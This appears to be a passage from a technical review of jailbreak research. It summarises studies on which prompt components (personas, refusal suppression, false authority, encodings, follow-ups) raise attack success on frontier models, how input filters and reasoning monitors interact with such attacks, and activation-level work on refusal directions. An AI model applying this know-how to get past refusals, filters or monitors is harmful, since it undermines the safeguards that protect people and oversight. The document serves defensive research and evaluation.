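Labelling errors add to the problem. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tested 2,361 hypotheses with labels from 18 language models and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even with the best models' labels, about 31 percent of the conclusions were wrong, and missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some judgements about ideology and framing.

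That figure does not apply directly to jailbreak features, and Pan and colleagues checked a sample of labels by hand. But labeling errors can also make an indirect cause look direct. If GPT-4o often mislabels positive characters while a program counts length exactly, the analysis can attribute part of the persona's effect to length.

### What shuffling the labels can show

As a check, Pan and colleagues shuffled the responses among the prompts and trained the system again. The number of arrows in its graph fell from 213 to 78, and its F1 score for predicting responses, which balances missed labels against false ones, fell from 0.81 to 0.66. They conclude that the original graph reflects causal dependencies. But shuffling breaks every association between prompts and responses, whether causal or not, so a system that had learned only correlations would also get worse.

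The arrow counts raise another doubt. Turning one graph into the other requires adding, removing or reversing 135 arrows. Since $213 - 78 = 135$, every arrow in the shuffled graph also appears in the original. Shuffling the responses leaves the relations between features intact, so a sound method should lose only arrows that involve responses. If only those arrows were lost, each of the five responses had roughly 25 or more of the 37 features as direct causes, and being a direct cause does little to distinguish a feature from the others. If some of the lost arrows connected two features, the method's results changed for relations that the shuffling had not affected.

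*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) presents a more demanding check. It randomly swaps the variables' positions in the graph and tests whether the original graph matches the independencies in the data better than the scrambled versions do. In many settings, graphs from discovery algorithms and simulated experts failed this test. It could also reject a poor jailbreak graph, although the paper advises caution with graphs learned from data by an algorithm.

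### What a randomised edit would add

An experimenter could take the same templates, choose some at random, and change one feature, such as the number of task steps. Random choice prevents the writer's skill, or anything else about the original template, from determining which prompts get the change. Several features can vary independently in one experiment, without testing all $2^{37}$ combinations of 37 yes-or-no features. The usual quantity to estimate is the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines in essentially this form:

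$$\mathrm{AMCE}_j = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-j}}\bigl[\bar{Y}(\ell, a_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, a_{-j})\bigr].$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average outcome, $\ell$ and $\ell_0$ are two levels of feature $j$, and $a_{-j}$ is all the other features. The result depends on how often each combination of the other features occurs. In the factorial experiment of Chowdhury and colleagues, the persona's average effect is about 18 points if all four contexts have equal weight.

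An edit to a jailbreak feature needs a comparison with paraphrases that alter a similar number of tokens, because even a random edit changes more than its target. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

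If a language model makes the edits, it may also change the tone or grammar. *RATE* (2024) addresses this with a second rewrite that reverses the intended change. Comparing the two rewritten versions helps cancel the side effects, because the model has rewritten both.

Pan and colleagues come closest to such an experiment with an attack tool they built on the graph. Using it to edit features identified as causes raised ASR from 23.7 to 28.0 percent on Qwen and from 14.3 to 15.1 percent on Llama 3. Padding the prompts with meaningless tokens to nearly the same length gave an ASR of 23.8 or 24.7 percent on Qwen, depending on the token, and about 14 percent on Llama 3. Length therefore does not explain the gain on Qwen, and the gain on Llama 3 is small enough to be noise.

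This is weaker evidence than a randomised edit of one feature would give. Pan and colleagues did not compare the changes with paraphrases or with edits to features outside their list of causes, and they do not report results for each feature separately. In their example of an added task step, the new text specifies part of the answer's wording, so it is as much a response instruction as a step. The test shows that some meaningful edits help more than padding does, but not that task steps or positive characters caused the gain. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) does test its features by intervention, but it reads them from activations and edits the activations instead of the text.

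### Recovering the request from its wrapper

The same project produced a defensive tool that tries to write out the plain request hidden in a wrapped prompt, so that a safety filter can assess it. Pan and colleagues compared it with the same model fine-tuned without the graph, using ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 100. The tool averaged 21.7, and the model fine-tuned without the graph averaged 16.2. Both scores are low, though a correct summary in different words can score badly.

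With the defence in place, only 5 percent of the strengthened attacks succeeded on the study's own prompts. It is unclear how much the graph contributed, because the main text describes giving the tool both the graph and the wrapped prompt, while the appendix describes a training input that contains only the prompt.

Such a defence could work even if every causal arrow were wrong, since it only has to separate the request from the surrounding text. Similarly, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas found that small models recognised more harmful requests after copying out the readable text. Pan and colleagues say the tool should reduce needless refusals, but they report its effect only on attacks. For practical use, the main missing measurement is how often it misreads a harmless request inside an elaborate prompt.

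## Which building blocks still work on the frontier models of 2026

Combining components at random avoids most of the problems of inferring causes from finished templates. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues did this with commercial models (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for weaknesses. They found many reliable jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

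### Four roles

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks, which they call primitives. They adapted most from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own.

| Role | Number | What the block does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request | An unfinished document that the model has to complete |
| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the request without containing it | Persona, false authority, refusal suppression, invented examples of compliance |
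| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the content | Encoding, text turned into an image |
| Follow-up | 6 | Continues after the first answer | A fixed request for more detail |

Most of these match components that earlier studies tested. But a follow-up is not part of a template, because the attacker sends it after the model has answered.

A combination consists of one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, and optionally one transform and one follow-up. If every block could appear with every other, there would be

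$$23 \times 2^{21} \times 18 \times 7 \approx 6 \text{ billion}$$

combinations. Many are invalid, which leaves some hundreds of millions. Timm and colleagues allowed only one transform at a time because chains of them tend to produce prompts that the model cannot read, much as paired rewrites damaged each other in Bugnot and colleagues' study.

They drew 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer then wrote another 500, choosing blocks that tend to work in practice. Both pools gave each core strategy a roughly equal share, so the red-teamer could not rely on just one favourite. None of the attacks adapted to the model's answers. Adaptive attacks are often stronger but cost much more to run.

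### What counts as universal

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions with no stated purpose, and half made the harmful intent plain. When Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times without a wrapper, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. The models almost always refused these requests, unlike the borderline ones in the persuasion experiments.

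To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. They tried those that succeeded on at least half on 24 more requests, and those that did so again on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in at least one domain, even if it did not work on every model.

An answer counted as a success only if a language model judged that it complied with the request, was relevant to it, and contained at least half the harmful points on a list written for that request. This excludes answers that sound helpful but leave out the dangerous part. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the model missed 23.6 percent of the successes and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes.

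These errors make the criterion stricter than it looks. If the error rates were the same for every combination, one that truly worked on a share $p$ of requests would have an average measured success rate of

$$0.764p + 0.023(1-p),$$

which reaches 75 percent only when $p$ is about 98 percent. The number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably an underestimate.

### Results for four models

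| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert pool was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate the expert's advantage. An expert combination was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert combinations came from one red-teamer, though, and another might have done better or worse.

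Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their method would have to spend more than about $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3 percent, so several hundred thousand of the hundreds of millions of possible combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, many of them close variants of one another. Tests two weeks before also found no universal jailbreaks for the two companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

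On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently over a suspected jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after access had resumed, so their result applies to the model with the added safeguards.

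### Which blocks helped

For each block, Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random combinations with and without it. They call the difference the marginal lift. Because they chose the blocks independently, the marginal lift estimates the average marginal component effect, which Pan and colleagues could not estimate from their collection of finished templates.

The five blocks that the expert favoured most, relative to the random pool, all had positive lift. Five that the expert left out had lifts near zero or below. The expert chose blocks from experience and the lifts came from the random pool, so the comparison is a fair test of the expert's judgement, at least for these ten blocks.

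To avoid helping attackers, Timm and colleagues identify these blocks only by number. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says many of the most effective techniques resemble social engineering of "a rather credulous individual". The interview covers six families of techniques: appeals to authority, refusal suppression, personas, compliant openings, obfuscation and follow-ups. The host, Nathan Labenz, summarises the findings as mostly social pressure, with marginal gains from obfuscation. Neither names the families that had no effect or made attacks less successful.

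Several components from the 2023 experiments still appear to help, at least on models with weaker safeguards. Refusal suppression should matter less on models trained to leave out the dangerous detail. Its place on the list does not contradict this, because GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developer described such training, had no universal jailbreaks.

The lifts are only a few percentage points, and some may be noise. Suppose the success rates of individual combinations had a standard deviation of 20 points. The lift of an augmentation that appeared in half of the 1,000 combinations would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. Each combination has at most one transform, so a single transform can appear in only about 59 combinations on average. Its standard error would be at least about 2.7 points, so a small difference between two encodings would be weak evidence that one works better.

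Lift also means something different for core strategies, because every combination has exactly one. It compares each strategy with the average of the other 22, not with the bare request. A story could have negative lift and still work much better than the bare request.

### Small lifts and strong combinations

A lift of a few points can be consistent with the expert raising the share of universal jailbreaks on Grok from 6 to 77 percent. Lift is an average over many poor combinations, so if a block helps only when two or three others are present, its lift across the random pool will be small. The 75 percent threshold also exaggerates differences, because a combination whose success rate rises from 70 to 76 percent becomes a universal jailbreak.

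Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that most of these techniques work only when combined. This fits the factorial experiment on small open models, where components did little alone and much more in pairs. Timm and colleagues do not publish interactions between blocks, so readers cannot tell from their figures which blocks depend on each other. The random pool could provide estimates for some of these interactions, because many of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 augmentations would occur often enough for a rough comparison.

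The expert also left out blocks that lowered success, which may have mattered as much as choosing good ones. A random combination can contain several useful blocks and one that makes the attack obvious.

### What the 0.93 correlation measures

Timm and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.93 between the success rates of random and expert combinations across ten pairs of a model and a domain, such as Grok in cyber or Gemini in chemistry. Random combinations tended to succeed most on the same pairs where expert ones did. This does not show that the same techniques worked in both kinds of combination.

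Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on existing weak points more effective but did not uncover different ones. The data support this for domains, but they cannot show whether the expert found new ways to exploit a weak domain. The expert was also limited to the same 67 blocks. With only ten data points, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.7, and the points are not independent because they come from two models.

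Because of the correlation, developers can use cheap random testing to find where safeguards are weakest, though it would underestimate how weak they are.

### Transfer between models and domains

For Grok and Gemini, Timm and colleagues also calculated lifts separately for each model and domain. They show three blocks that consistently raised success across both models and all domains, and three whose effects varied. Ranking components by a single average can therefore be misleading, since a block that helps in one domain may do nothing in another.

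Whole combinations transferred best when the expert had chosen them. Most universal jailbreaks from the random pool worked in only one domain, while many of the expert's worked in three or more. Gleave suggests that people are better at recognising patterns that will generalise, whereas a search can settle on one that happens to work locally. It may also have helped that the expert had not tuned the combinations to any model or domain.

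There was no comparable transfer to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. No combination was universal on either model, so the experiment provides little evidence about which blocks would matter there. Results varied much more between models than between techniques, as they did for the carrier classes that Fang and colleagues tested on ten older models.

On the two weaker models, random search found universal jailbreaks in every domain except biology. The expert found ten in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so SpaceXAI's changes seem to have protected only biology.

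Judging errors may account for part of this exception. The automated judge missed a third of the successful biology answers in the human-labelled sample. At that rate, a combination that worked every time would have a measured success rate of about 67 percent and usually fail the 75 percent criterion. Ten combinations still met the criterion on Grok 4.3.

Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking a model took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models are not automatically safer, and developers have invested unevenly in safeguards across domains.

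### Published wording and the mechanism behind it

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques instead of copying them. They expected exact copies to do worse because companies patch their models against widely circulated prompts. On this view, a technique's mechanism still works on new models, but its published wording soon stops working.

The success of the rewritten blocks shows that techniques discussed for years can still defeat some 2026 models when someone writes them afresh. But Timm and colleagues did not test the original wording alongside their own, so they did not measure how much patching matters. The best evidence for patching still comes from the late-2023 version of GPT-3.5, on which spelling mistakes restored much of a familiar template's success.

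Whether published jailbreak wording still works depends on the developer, because some companies do not patch even the exact wording. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, and found that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unmodified. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attacks on the model succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain tested.

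Researchers could test this directly by writing a few new versions of several public templates, keeping the same components, and sending both the originals and the new versions to the same models. If the new versions did better only on models released after the original became public, patching would be the likely reason. If they also did better on older models, the rewriting had probably improved the prompts.

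### Why attacks fitted to one model transfer poorly

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, offer an explanation for attacks that a program optimises against one model and then tries on another. To measure how much each part of a prompt affects how a model interprets the user's intent, they appended an unfinished sentence about that intent, deleted parts of the prompt one at a time, and recorded how much the model's next-word prediction changed.

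The demonstration used two chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family. The attacks came from the 7-billion-parameter version, and the 13-billion-parameter version was the new target. The table gives the share of total influence that came from the added attack text in the example, and the rest came from the request itself.

| Added text | Original model (%) | Original model, parts reordered (%) | New model (%) |
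|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string of gibberish | 63 | 40 | 35 |
| Readable text revised by a program | 67 | 49 | 43 |

The attack text made the words that revealed the harmful aim less influential on the original model. This effect was much weaker on the new model, which refused. Reordering the text made the attack less effective on the original model too. Lin and colleagues conclude that the optimisation had overfitted, producing text whose effect depended on the exact sequence of tokens and on one model's parameters.

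The evidence is narrow because the percentages describe one request and two closely related models from 2023. A change in influence might also accompany a refusal without causing it. Lin and colleagues did not test reordering on templates that people wrote without optimisation, which might be just as sensitive to order.

The overfitting account fits what has happened since. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that strings optimised on open models now transfer less well to commercial ones, because companies' training methods have grown further apart. FAR.AI's blocks had no single model to overfit to, and some consistently raised success on both Grok and Gemini. But the same blocks failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so avoiding overfitting is not enough to make a block transfer.

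### Did the models recognise the harm?

A model might comply with a request because it does not classify the request as harmful. To check, Timm and colleagues showed each of the four models every request and asked only whether a responsible assistant should refuse it. The models gave the answer "harmful" in 1,439 of 1,440 classifications. The exception was a request about explosives, which Grok 4.5 classified as safe.

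Timm and colleagues counted a blocked or refused classification as a "harmful" label. This matters most for Fable 5, whose API blocked every bare request in a separate test. The classification prompts contained the same requests, so many of Fable 5's labels may reflect a filter rather than the model's own judgement. Gemini's API blocked almost nothing in the domains where Gemini was vulnerable, so its labels there are better evidence of the model's judgement.

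In the classification test, the models were given the requests without wrappers, so Gemini could classify a plain request as harmful and still miss the same harm inside a wrapper. Small models often did this when Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas hid requests in structured text. The test rules out only the simplest explanation, that the models classified the requests as acceptable even without a wrapper.

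According to The Cognitive Revolution, requests that stated a harmful purpose were also barely harder to jailbreak than technical requests that left it out, even though the models had refused all of them without a wrapper. Some wrappers must therefore have worked despite words that revealed the purpose, which weakens the idea that wrappers work mainly by making a request's purpose look innocent.

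### How filters change what a component's effect means

The factorial experiment and most ablations on open models measured the model alone. A commercial product usually has more layers. A filter may read the prompt before the model does, and monitors may read the model's reasoning, its activations or its finished answer. An attack has to get past all of them, so for a wrapper with components $S$ the attack success rate is

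$$v(S) = a(S)\,m(S)\,b(S).$$

Here $a$ is the chance that the prompt passes the input filter, $m$ is the chance that the model then produces a harmful answer, and $b$ is the chance that the answer gets past the remaining monitors. A component can raise $v$ by changing any of the three.

Suppose the bakery adds a filter that stops most messages mentioning gingerbread. Writing the word backwards gets past the filter but leaves the model exactly as willing to reveal the recipe. The retired-baker persona makes the model more willing but does not affect the filter. With invented numbers, and no monitor on the answer, the results could look like this:

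| Wrapper | Passes the filter (%) | Model then complies (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Backwards word | 90 | 20 | 18 |
| Persona | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Both | 90 | 80 | 72 |

Adding the backwards word to the persona raises attack success by 64 points, although it has no effect on the model's refusal. The two components have an interaction of $72 - 18 - 8 + 2 = 48$ points only because the attack has to pass two barriers. Neither component changes how the other works. Part of the advantage of stacked techniques on commercial models could have the same cause, but a researcher who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether it does.

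A component can look effective even if it makes the model less compliant. If the backwards word had confused the model enough to halve its compliance, the combination would still have succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the persona alone.

Timm and colleagues recorded how often each API blocked bare requests before the model produced any text. The table gives the percentage blocked in each domain, averaged over their two sets of requests.

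| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 39 | 82 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 90 | 11 | 8 | 88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gemini and Grok blocked most biology requests, and biology was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreaks for them. This suggests that filters partly explain the result. But Grok also blocked 39 percent of chemistry requests, and chemistry was the domain where jailbreaking it took the least effort, according to an estimate that discounts near-duplicate attacks. A filter that recognises a plain request may miss the same request inside a jailbreak template.

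GPT-5.6 Sol shows that defences other than blocking before generation can also be effective. Its API let through about 90% or more of the bare requests in chemistry, explosives, and the radiological and nuclear domain, yet no combination was universal in any of these domains. Refusal training, later monitors, or both must have stopped the attacks. The counts of blocked requests don't show which, and because they cover only bare requests, they also don't show how often the filters stopped wrapped ones.

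A component's effect can therefore change when a company adds a filter or monitor, even if the model stays the same. Gleave explains that a simple cipher could get a request past early input filters while the main model still read it easily. The model then usually reasons about the request in ordinary language, which a monitor can read. An encoding may thus work well against a product that filters only prompts but fail against one that also monitors reasoning. Monitors that read the model's activations rely on the same internal representations as the model, so text that misleads the model may mislead them too.

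There is no strict division between encodings that evade filters and personas that get models to comply. Gleave was surprised to find that social engineering also worked on separate safeguards, which are not trained to hold a conversation or respond to arguments. A claim of authority might lower a filter's estimate of danger as well as the model's tendency to refuse.

Companies could often tell whether a filter or the underlying model stopped an attempt by recording where it stopped, or by testing the same combinations of components with the filters off. Outside researchers can usually do neither, so they have to treat a component's lift on a commercial model as its effect on the whole product. A low lift on Fable 5 would not show that the underlying model resists the component, because a filter may have blocked the prompt before it reached the model.

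### Models from the autumn of 2026

FAR.AI promised in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to update its results as companies release new models. Other organisations have since tested newer models, though with different attacks and criteria. The chemical and biological misuse benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* each cover 54 models and give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons requests, the chance was 5.7 percent on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November. For biological weapons requests, it was 6.2 percent on Gemini 4 Neon.

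These figures show that jailbreaks still sometimes work on the newest models, but they cannot be compared with FAR.AI's counts. A 5.7 percent chance per attempt could come from a few attacks that nearly always work or from many that rarely do, and only the first kind would be universal jailbreaks. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, so the rates also depend on what the contestants chose to try. The rates do not show which components made the attacks succeed.

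In December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that includes common adversarial techniques. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which researchers need to do when they study components on commercial products. If they also selected components at random, they could estimate separately how much each component helps a prompt get past the API and how much it changes the model's answer.

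## What a successful jailbreak changes inside the model

Attack success rates show whether a model complied, but not how a template overcame its refusal training. Researchers who have a model's weights can compare its activations when it refuses a request with its activations when a template gets it to answer the same request. These experiments, mostly on open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, test whether different templates act through one mechanism or several. They also provide limited new evidence about competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

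### How researchers read and edit activations

Chowdhury and colleagues calculated their contrast vector from harmful and harmless requests. The vector is a direction in the space of a model's possible states, and researchers can measure how far any new state lies along such a direction. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the state, such as whether the model will refuse. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, while a nonlinear probe can also use interactions between them.

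Reading shows only that a state contains some information, which the model may not use. To test whether it matters, researchers change the state and let the model continue. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction. Patching copies in activations from a run on another prompt. Removing a direction $\hat r$ of length 1 replaces the state $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r,$$

which leaves everything else in the state unchanged. A strong edit can also make the model produce nonsense, so a fall in attack success is informative only if the answers stay coherent.

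### One refusal direction, then several

Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse. They also found that optimised strings of gibberish suppress this direction, which suggested that every jailbreak might work by weakening it.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) then found several independent directions that control refusal. So even if editing the model along one direction switches refusal off, a particular template may work by making a different change.

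Neither result favours one hypothesis over the other, because an instruction could compete with refusal by suppressing one of these directions, and an unfamiliar kind of prompt could fail to activate it.

### Different templates, similar vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 kinds of jailbreak, most of them from Wei and colleagues, on 352 harmful requests. They used four chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each request with a jailbreak, they took the model's state in a middle layer at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the state for the same request without the jailbreak.

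These differences clustered by type of jailbreak. Even the optimised strings formed a cluster, although each was different gibberish. In the Vicuna models, related components were also close together. Refusal suppression was near a set of style rules, and AIM, the amoral persona, was near the compliant opening. AIM's place near the opening fits the suspicion that the version used by Wei and colleagues, which included a villain's laugh, worked partly as a persona.

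Clusters are weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because prompts that share most of their words produce similar states however they affect refusal. Ball and colleagues therefore averaged the differences for each kind of jailbreak into a jailbreak vector and used it for steering. They subtracted each vector while the model processed attacks of many kinds that had succeeded before. In a second test, they added each vector while the model processed harmful requests with no jailbreak. The table gives the range of attack success rates across vectors, in percent.

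| Model | Vector subtracted from successful attacks | Random vector subtracted | Vector added to plain requests | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13 | 66 | 34–83 | 3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14 | 57 | 43–89 | 19 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4 | 61 | 27–93 | 0 |
| MPT 7B | 0–11 | 71 | 41–69 | 19 |

A vector from one kind of jailbreak thus stopped most attacks of other kinds, including attacks that Wei and colleagues assign to the other hypothesis. The random vectors also stopped many attacks, but partly by damaging the answers. On Qwen, for example, a random vector cut off some AIM answers after a few words.

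Ball and colleagues infer that the jailbreaks share a component, and they still suggested a common mechanism when they published the paper at a conference in 2026. But their method would find a shared component even if every template worked differently. Each vector is the difference between a prompt that the model answers and one that it refuses, so it should contain whatever distinguishes answering from refusing, and the templates may have nothing else in common.

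The vectors also succeed at different rates from the text they came from. On Vicuna 13B, the compliant opening succeeded on 66 percent of requests as text but only 34 percent as a vector. On Qwen, refusal suppression succeeded on 47 percent as text and 73 percent as a vector. The average state at one token evidently leaves out some of what makes a template work, and the vector may have effects that are unrelated to how the template works.

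### Probes that fail on new methods

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* concludes instead that different jailbreak methods work through different nonlinear features. Using 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods, it trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict success from the model's internal states at the prompt's tokens, before the model had written anything. The probes were accurate on the methods they had been trained on but transferred poorly to others.

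Edits guided by the nonlinear probes jailbroke Gemma-7B more reliably than 34 of the 35 jailbreak methods did. The features the probes had learned could therefore affect refusal, but this does not show that the original prompts succeeded through those features.

A probe may also transfer poorly because it has learned to detect the kind of template instead of the attack's success. If radio-play templates nearly always obtain the gingerbread recipe and templates with scattered characters nearly never do, a probe that only distinguishes the two would predict success well but fail on the first template of a new kind. The clusters Ball and colleagues found show that the kind of template is easy to read from the activations. Testing a probe on successes and failures of the same template would remove this shortcut.

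The steering and probe results are compatible because templates can share a signal that controls refusal and still differ in the features that best predict success. The poor transfer also does not help decide between the two hypotheses, because methods that exploit different conflicts could differ as much as methods that exploit different gaps in safety training.

### Less harm, or less refusal?

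Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks weaken the model's representation of a request as harmful. They built a harm direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, then measured how closely the model's internal state at the end of the prompt matched that direction. Successful jailbreaks lowered the match in most of the models, though much less in MPT.

The size of the reduction did not correspond to attack success. On Qwen, a template with an evil persona reduced the match only slightly but succeeded on 97 percent of requests. Two templates that place the harmful request among unrelated writing tasks tended to reduce the match most, yet one of them succeeded on only 33 percent of requests to Vicuna 13B. Both of these templates end with a harmless task, such as writing a biscuit recipe. The model's state at the end of the prompt may therefore have reflected that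 task, even if the model had detected the harm earlier.

Harm is also hard to separate from refusal at the end of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues had found that the model's state there encodes the decision to refuse, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, so a harm direction built from that state may actually measure refusal. When Ball and colleagues built the direction from all tokens instead, the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT.

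Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode harmfulness at the tokens of the request and refusal at the tokens after it. They also showed that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without reversing the model's judgement of harm. This clarifies the safety-relay attenuation that Chowdhury and colleagues measured, because the contrast that faded was at the start of the answer, after the request.

Qin and colleagues, whose villain personas sharply raised attack success, also found that some role-playing models mentioned a risk in their reasoning and complied anyway. A model's written reasoning may not reveal what determined its answer. But a model that mentions a risk has detected it, so these personas cannot have worked only by preventing models from detecting harm.

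Competing objectives easily explains this, since the instruction to stay in character could outweigh the training to refuse. Mismatched generalization also explains it if safety training taught the model to link harm with refusal when speaking as an assistant, but that link did not extend to speaking as a character. The evidence weakens only the narrow version of mismatched generalization, in which the model overlooks the harm because the prompt is unfamiliar.

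### Three attacks with three internal patterns

Measuring harm and refusal separately shows differences between attacks. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method that ties the two signals together, compared three attacks: DAN, a persona without rules; PAIR, a program that repeatedly revises a readable prompt based on the target's answers; and CodeAttack, Ren and colleagues' wrapper, which writes the request as code.

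| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | Intact | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Reversed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

CodeAttack provides the strongest evidence for mismatched generalization. Its prompts produced internal states close to those for harmless prompts, as expected if harm is hard to recognize in an unfamiliar form. This is consistent with the finding that the small models often missed harm inside structured text but found it after copying out the words.

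DAN fits both hypotheses, for the same reasons as the role-played models that acknowledged a risk. PAIR doesn't fit either one neatly. It is unclear why the refusal signal was active if the prompt looked harmless, and something must have outweighed that signal for the attack to succeed. Competing objectives could have done so. But PAIR rewrites the request as well as the text around it, so the reversed harm signal may partly reflect a request that had actually become milder.

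These patterns are strong evidence against a single account of how all jailbreaks affect the prompt, but they do not yet show which template component caused each one. A DAN template, for example, contains a persona, claims about rules, and instructions for the answer. Identifying which of these suppressed refusal would require an ablation that records both signals.

### LOCA: the fewest changes that restore refusal

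An average over many attacks can hide such differences, so *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tries to explain one successful jailbreak at a time. Its method, LOCA, looks for the smallest set of changes to the model's activations that makes it refuse again.

LOCA draws the possible changes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often label these directions by reading the texts that activate them. Requests for computer code might activate one direction, and requests for violence another.

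The method runs the model on the plain request, which it refuses, and on the jailbroken version, which it answers. The two prompts differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until each token in the longer prompt has a partner. For token $i$ and dictionary direction $v$, it then estimates the effect of a patch as

$$d(i,v) = \bigl[\nabla_{h_i} D \cdot v\bigr]\,\bigl[(h_i^{\text{plain}} - h_i)\cdot v\bigr].$$

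Here $D$ measures how much the model's prediction for the first token of its answer differs from its prediction after the plain request. The first bracket is how strongly $D$ responds to movement along $v$, and the second is the distance between the two states in that direction. LOCA makes the change that should reduce $D$ most, recalculates everything, and repeats.

Kumar and Ahuja tested up to 20 changes per prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed about 6 changes on average in its best layers. It needed about 9 on Gemma-3-27B, 10 on Qwen3-8B and 12 on Gemma-2-2B. By comparison, steering with Arditi and colleagues' direction changed the state at every token of the prompt.

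Two earlier methods usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Both averaged a direction's influence over all tokens and picked all their changes at once. LOCA did worse on Gemma-2-2B when Kumar and Ahuja gave it these two properties. Picking all the changes at once ignores interactions between them, since the second change may be redundant once the first is made. Adding up the effects of single components ignores interactions in the same way. The comparison with the earlier methods is somewhat unfair, because they had other purposes and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them.

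### What the six changes do and do not explain

Kumar and Ahuja examined one template that claims to put Llama in a developer mode. They restored refusal with two changes in a middle layer, strengthening a direction that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to requests for code. A fake special mode looks like a typical case of competing objectives, because it orders the model to drop its rules. This one also seems to have made the request resemble ordinary programming, which is closer to mismatched generalization.

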